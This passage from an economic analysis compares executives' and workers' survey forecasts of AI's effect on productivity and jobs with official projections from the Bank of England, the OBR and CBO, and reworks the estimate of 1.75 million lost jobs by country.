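These findings make it harder to dismiss the workers' forecast as uninformed. If AI were about to cause large layoffs, many employees would probably sense it. But the signs a worker can notice, such as falling orders or a nervous manager, are signs of trouble at the company. Workers would see much weaker signs at a profitable company that uses AI to hire less. Six months is also a short horizon, and neither study concerns AI. The research is better evidence that workers can tell whether their employer is in difficulty than that they can predict how many people it will employ in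 2028.

### Reasons to exaggerate or play down AI's effect

Executives have a motive to talk up AI. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the business researcher Mark Ma describes an analysis of AI investments and layoffs announced by US public companies over five years. As companies announced more AI investments, they also announced more job cuts attributed to AI. Ma argues that managers who have spent heavily on AI need to show a return, and that cutting staff is a quick way to produce one.

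Share prices barely moved on average after the layoff announcements. Shares in some companies, such as the payments firm Block, did jump, and managers may still hope for a similar rise.

This motive should matter less in the executive panels because the central banks do not publish individual companies' answers. It would also apply to few respondents in Britain, where only about 2% of firms answering the DMP are listed on a stock exchange. The panel's weights keep a few very large companies from dominating the results.

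Executives can still deceive themselves when their answers are confidential. A chief executive who has just approved an expensive AI contract may sincerely expect too much of it. Shrinking British firms forecast deeper job cuts from AI, perhaps partly as an excuse, but managers' tendency to extrapolate could also explain those forecasts.

Some executives may prefer to play down job losses. When Baslandze and colleagues asked finance executives to rate their reasons for investing in AI from 0 to 4, production efficiency averaged 2.9 and reducing labour costs averaged 2.0. These ratings may reflect the executives' real priorities, but efficiency is also a more comfortable reason to give for someone who expects it to mean fewer staff.

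Workers have less to gain than executives from a misleading answer, but they may discount bad news about an employer they depend on. Managers do something similar with their own careers. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce employment at their organisation, but only 13% said it made them anxious about their own career. Some may have good reason to feel safe, since many held senior positions and the risk is greater for routine office jobs.

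Ma's research offers some evidence against the idea that workers are simply too optimistic. In millions of Glassdoor reviews, comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general. People who write reviews are not a random sample, and someone who has just lost a job has more reason to write one. The reviews also contain opinions about AI, not forecasts of staffing. Still, the reviews make it less likely that workers forecast more jobs out of loyalty to their employers.

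Each group's possible biases could therefore make its forecast too high or too low, and there is no reliable estimate of how large any of them are. They are a reason to be less certain about both forecasts, but not to adjust either by a particular amount.

### AI has advanced since the surveys closed

The last executives answered the survey in January 2026, and the workers answered a month earlier. AI models have become much more capable since then, particularly at long tasks with little supervision. A respondent who pictured a chatbot that drafts emails was predicting the effects of a different product from the agents companies were installing by mid-2026.

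In McKinsey's survey, 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were expanding their use of AI agents beyond trials in mid-2026, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools.

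More capable models make it more likely that both groups' productivity forecasts were too low. The implications for the employment forecasts are less clear, because both the displacement effect and the scale effect could grow. Companies have changed more slowly than the models. The share of McKinsey's respondents reporting any gain in operating profit from AI did not rise between 2025 and 2026, and one in five said running costs were limiting how much AI their organisation used.

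## What the forecasts imply for national productivity and employment

The pooled executive forecast of a 1.44% productivity gain over three years averages just under half a percentage point a year. The table divides each group's three-year forecasts by three, and compounding would make almost no difference.

| AI's effect per year, in percentage points | Productivity | Employment | Implied output |
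|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled executives | +0.48 | −0.23 | +0.25 |
| US executives | +0.75 | −0.40 | +0.35 |
| UK executives | +0.62 | −0.45 | +0.17 |
| German executives | +0.29 | −0.02 | +0.27 |
| Australian executives | +0.31 | +0.02 | +0.32 |
| US workers | +0.31 | +0.15 | +0.46 |

These figures are AI's contribution to growth, not total growth. If an American firm's productivity would have risen by 1% a year without AI, the average executive's forecast implies that it will rise by 1.75% a year with AI.

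In February, Yotzov and colleagues wrote that such gains, taken at face value, could reverse the long-run decline in productivity growth in many advanced economies. In the March version, they more cautiously described a sizable improvement on a long period of weak growth.

### Compared with official projections

British executives expected AI alone to deliver almost as much productivity growth as the Bank of England projected from all sources. In February 2026 the Bank estimated that potential productivity, meaning what the economy can sustainably produce per hour of work, had grown by about 0.5% a year since 2024. It projected that productivity would contribute 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 percentage points to growth in 2026, 2027 and 2028, a total of 2.1 points. The executives expected 1.86% from AI. The Bank probably expected less from AI than the executives did. Otherwise, both forecasts could be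 right only if everything else that affects British productivity added almost nothing overall, which is possible because the Bank expected Brexit to keep holding productivity back.

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official fiscal forecaster, had a similar outlook at the time of the survey. Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* gives its November 2025 projections as 0.7% for 2026 and 0.8% for each of the next two years. The OBR issued a new forecast in October 2026. According to AllMind's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour*, the OBR has estimated that AI could add up to 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth over the next decade, probably in the second half of that period. British executives expected a gain of similar size much sooner.

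The contrast is greater in the United States. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares forecasts for Congress, assumes that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity from 2026 to 2036, according to the think tank AEI. Fortune (2026) reports that this would make American output 1% higher in 2036 than without AI. American executives' answers imply a 1.06% increase by late 2028, about the same gain in three years as CBO expects in ten. Even American workers forecast a productivity gain about three times CBO's annual rate.

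American productivity has recently grown much faster than British productivity, though probably not because of AI. Huxiu's *美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026) summarises a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. American output per hour has risen by 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3% between 2013 and 2019. CSIS attributes the increase to firms that kept more staff than they needed during the pandemic and later expanded without hiring many more. Six measures of how far AI had spread in each industry did not help explain where productivity had improved.

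A one-off adjustment of this kind eventually ends. If growth then returned to 1.3% and AI added 0.75 points, the total would be about 2%, lower than the recent rate. American executives could therefore be right about AI even if national productivity growth slows.

### Total factor productivity and sales per employee

Yotzov and colleagues cite three earlier estimates by economists of AI's effect on productivity, which range from far below the executives' forecasts to far above them. Acemoglu (2025) estimated that AI would raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. Misch and colleagues (2025), in an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimated a gain of about 1.1% for Europe over five years. Briggs and Kodnani of Goldman Sachs (2023) estimated that generative AI could add 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth for ten years.

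Total factor productivity (TFP) measures output relative to all the labour and capital that produce it, while labour productivity counts only the labour. Suppose a warehouse buys 30% more packing machines and ships 9% more parcels with the same staff. Its labour productivity rises by 9%, but its TFP hardly changes, because the extra machines account for nearly all the extra parcels. (This follows the Bank of England's assumption that 1% more capital adds about a third of a percent to output.)

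On the same assumption, better technology makes further investment worthwhile, and once that investment has taken place, labour productivity rises by about one and a half times as much as TFP. This rough conversion turns Acemoglu's upper limit into a labour productivity gain of 1% over ten years, or 0.1 points a year, the same as CBO's assumption. The European estimate becomes about 0.33 points a year, close to the German executives' 0.29. American executives expected over seven times Acemoglu's maximum annual rate and half of Goldman Sachs's.

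The distinction also matters for judging recent American productivity growth. A San Francisco Fed measure of TFP, which corrects for how hard firms work their staff and equipment, rose by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, according to Huxiu, while labour productivity rose by 2.5%.

Sales per employee can rise faster than either measure when a firm replaces staff with services bought from other businesses. For example, a company with 100 employees and £10 million in sales might spend £4 million on goods and services from other businesses, leaving £6 million of value added, the part that counts towards GDP. If it replaces two employees with an AI service costing £60,000 a year and sells the same amount, sales per employee rise by 2%, but value added per employee rises by only 1%, because half of the apparent gain belongs to the AI supplier. The executives' forecasts could therefore overstate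 the effect on national productivity, particularly in Britain, where job cuts account for most of the expected gain.

### Reworking the 1.75 million jobs

The estimate of 1.75 million fewer jobs by 2028 comes from multiplying the pooled 0.7% cut by the number of people employed in the four countries, which Yotzov and colleagues put at over 250 million in the February version. But the pooled average gives the large German sample far more weight than Germany's share of employment justifies, so the next table applies each country's own forecast to a rounded figure for its employment.

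| Country | People in work | Executives' forecast | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 160 million | −1.19% | −1,900,000 |
| United Kingdom | 34 million | −1.36% | −460,000 |
| Germany | 46 million | −0.06% | −30,000 |
| Australia | 15 million | +0.05% | +10,000 |
| Total | 255 million | −0.94% | about −2.4 million |

The total is more than a third higher than the published figure, and about 80% of the losses are American. Weighting by employment would also raise the average productivity forecast, from 1.44% to about 1.9%.

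These numbers, like the original calculation, are based on the total number of people in work. That total includes civil servants, state school teachers and the self-employed, but the executives mostly answered for private businesses with employees. The Atlanta Fed's estimate of national AI spending implies about 135 million private-sector employees in the United States. Applying the American forecast only to them gives 1.6 million fewer jobs. With a similar correction for Britain, the four-country total would be around 2 million, not far above the published 1.75 million.

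The value assigned to a "large" effect makes a bigger difference. If the forecasts changed in the same proportion in every country, counting large effects as 5% would lower the 2.4 million to 1.9 million, and counting them as 15% would raise it to about 4 million.

American workers forecast a 0.45% increase, which would mean about 700,000 more jobs. The two American forecasts differ by about 2.6 million jobs when applied to the same 160 million people.

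Either effect would be noticeable because official forecasters already expected little job growth. CBO (2026) projected that American payrolls would grow by an average of 105,000 jobs a month in 2026, 31,000 in 2027 and 42,000 in 2028, or about 2.1 million over the three years. The executives' forecast equals a loss of 45,000 to 53,000 jobs a month. If CBO's projection included none of these losses and nothing offset them, they would cancel at least three-quarters of the expected growth.

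### New firms and spending elsewhere

The forecasts leave out jobs at new firms. Yotzov and colleagues point out that Americans have been starting businesses much faster since 2021 than before the pandemic, and projections of new firms with employees have risen further since early 2025. Only some of these firms will exist because of AI. If those firms had five employees each, it would take about 380,000 of them to replace 1.9 million jobs.

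The surveys may also miss job losses at firms that close. An executive who expects AI to cut staff by 2% has probably not allowed for the chance that a competitor using AI will put the company out of business.

The forecasts also leave out most of the jobs that higher spending creates elsewhere. If AI lets a pharmacy chain operate with fewer staff and cut its prices, its customers can spend some of their savings in restaurants, which then hire more waiters. The pharmacy executive correctly reports that AI has reduced employment, but the restaurant owner sees only higher sales and has no reason to mention AI. The effect would be similar if the chain raised wages or dividends instead, although shareholders may save more of the money than customers would.

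To keep American employment at its previous level, output would have to rise by 2.25%, in line with productivity, instead of the 1.06% that executives' answers imply. New firms and higher spending would have to supply the other 1.2 percentage points or so. That is not implausible over three years, but it would not happen automatically, and the new jobs might require different skills or be in different places.

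For the same reasons, neither group's answers are a forecast of unemployment, which also depends on how many people want to work. CBO expected American unemployment to fall from 4.6% in 2026 to 4.4% in 2028 despite weak job growth, because lower immigration would slow the growth of the labour force. If 1.9 million jobs disappeared without being replaced, and each loss left one more person looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 1.1 percentage points higher. The losses that executives expect would almost certainly have a smaller effect, because some people would find other jobs, retire or stop looking.

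### Training, pay and trust

The gap between executives' and workers' expectations could itself have consequences if each group acts on its own. Nobody has measured these consequences directly, but research on how people respond to information about automation provides some indirect evidence.

Employees who expect AI to create jobs at their workplace have less reason to learn new skills. Lergetporer and colleagues (2023) found that workers underestimated how much of their own occupation could be automated. Telling them the experts' estimate increased their willingness to take further training by around five percentage points, particularly in highly automatable occupations. However, Golin and Rauh (2022) found that information about automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on plans to retrain, so correcting workers' expectations might affect how they vote more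 than whether they retrain.

The gap between executives' and workers' productivity forecasts could also affect pay. For an American employee earning $60,000 a year, a pay rise matching the executives' forecast would be worth about $800 more than one matching the workers' forecast. Workers who underestimate the gain may ask for too little. Jäger and colleagues (2024) found that workers adjusted their job search and bargaining plans when they learned what other employers actually paid, so publishing the executives' forecasts could conceivably have a similar effect. But an employer that plans to hire fewer people has less need to offer higher pay.

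The effect on trust is more speculative. If managers say AI will help the whole team and then quietly stop filling vacancies, staff will have good reason to doubt the next promise. Executives who warn of cuts that never come could drive away people they want to keep.

### An experiment with German tax firms

Changing employers' beliefs about automation does not necessarily change their staffing plans. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (*Beliefs about Bots*, 2025) tested this by surveying German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. They emailed everyone on the official register and kept responses from 1,736 active firms, half of which had nine employees or fewer.

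Respondents first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations could already be automated. Almost all gave lower figures than the experts at Germany's Institute for Employment Research, who put the share at 100% for tax clerks, 80% for certified tax assistants, 62% for tax advisers and 57% for auditors. The researchers then showed a randomly chosen group of respondents their own estimates next to the experts' figures. A control group saw only its own estimates.

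Respondents who saw the figures for all four occupations raised their estimates by 13 percentage points for clerks, 12 for assistants and 9 each for advisers and auditors. Brüll and colleagues then calculated how a change in beliefs of this size affected the firms' plans.

| Outcome | Effect of the change in beliefs |
|---|---|
| Planned hiring and dismissals over three years | No detectable effect |
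| Expected revenue growth | +1.6 points |
| Expected profit growth | +2.6 points |
| Expected wage growth | +0.3 points |
| Share of firms planning staff training | About +5 points, from 76% |

The researchers also matched respondents to Germany's largest collection of online job advertisements and found no change in the vacancies they posted.

Tax firms have unusual reasons to keep their clerks. The government fixes many of their fees, so they can increase revenue by serving more clients but not by raising prices. They also struggled to recruit, with more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023. In a business with falling demand and plenty of applicants, the same information might have led to job cuts. Dismissal plans also varied widely between these small firms, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect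 of the size executives forecast in the NBER survey.

Still, the results resemble the German executives' forecast of higher productivity with almost no change in employment. They also suggest that executives and workers would still have different expectations even if they agreed on what AI can do. When the tax firms learned that software could do much more of their clerks' work than they had thought, they mainly changed how much money they expected to make. The information led firms that already used AI regularly to plan fewer dismissals and less hiring, which is closer to what British executives expected.

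The small effect on wages is relevant to pay bargaining because these employers expected higher profits but planned to share little of them with staff. Brüll and colleagues compare this with Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish research, which estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains from chatbots reached workers' pay.

### How central banks have used the survey

The Bank of England cited the British forecast in its February 2026 analysis of productivity, which affects how fast the economy can grow without pushing up inflation. Firms expected AI to raise their productivity by around 0.6% a year. The Bank said productivity might grow faster than it projected if AI's benefits were larger than expected, but it kept its central projection below its long-run assumption of 1% a year. It also said that published estimates vary widely and that it would keep monitoring AI's effects on employment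 and productivity.

Productivity matters to the Bank mainly because it affects firms' costs. If wages rise by 3% and productivity by 1%, the labour cost per unit of output rises by about 2%. If AI adds another 0.6 points to productivity, that cost rises by only 1.4%, and firms have less reason to raise prices. The Bank could then set lower interest rates than it otherwise would, which would encourage some of the spending needed to replace lost jobs.

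Evidence from outside the panel also supports the British employment forecast. Businesses told the Bank's regional agents that they intended to meet increases in demand by investing in automation and AI rather than by hiring.

CBO completed its economic forecast on 3 December 2025, three weeks before the Atlanta Fed published the American executives' answers. Each 0.1-point change in annual productivity growth alters the total federal deficit over ten years by about $300 billion, according to Huxiu. If AI added 0.75 points a year for the whole decade instead of the 0.1 CBO assumes, the government would borrow almost $2 trillion less, but the executives' forecast covers only the first three of those years.
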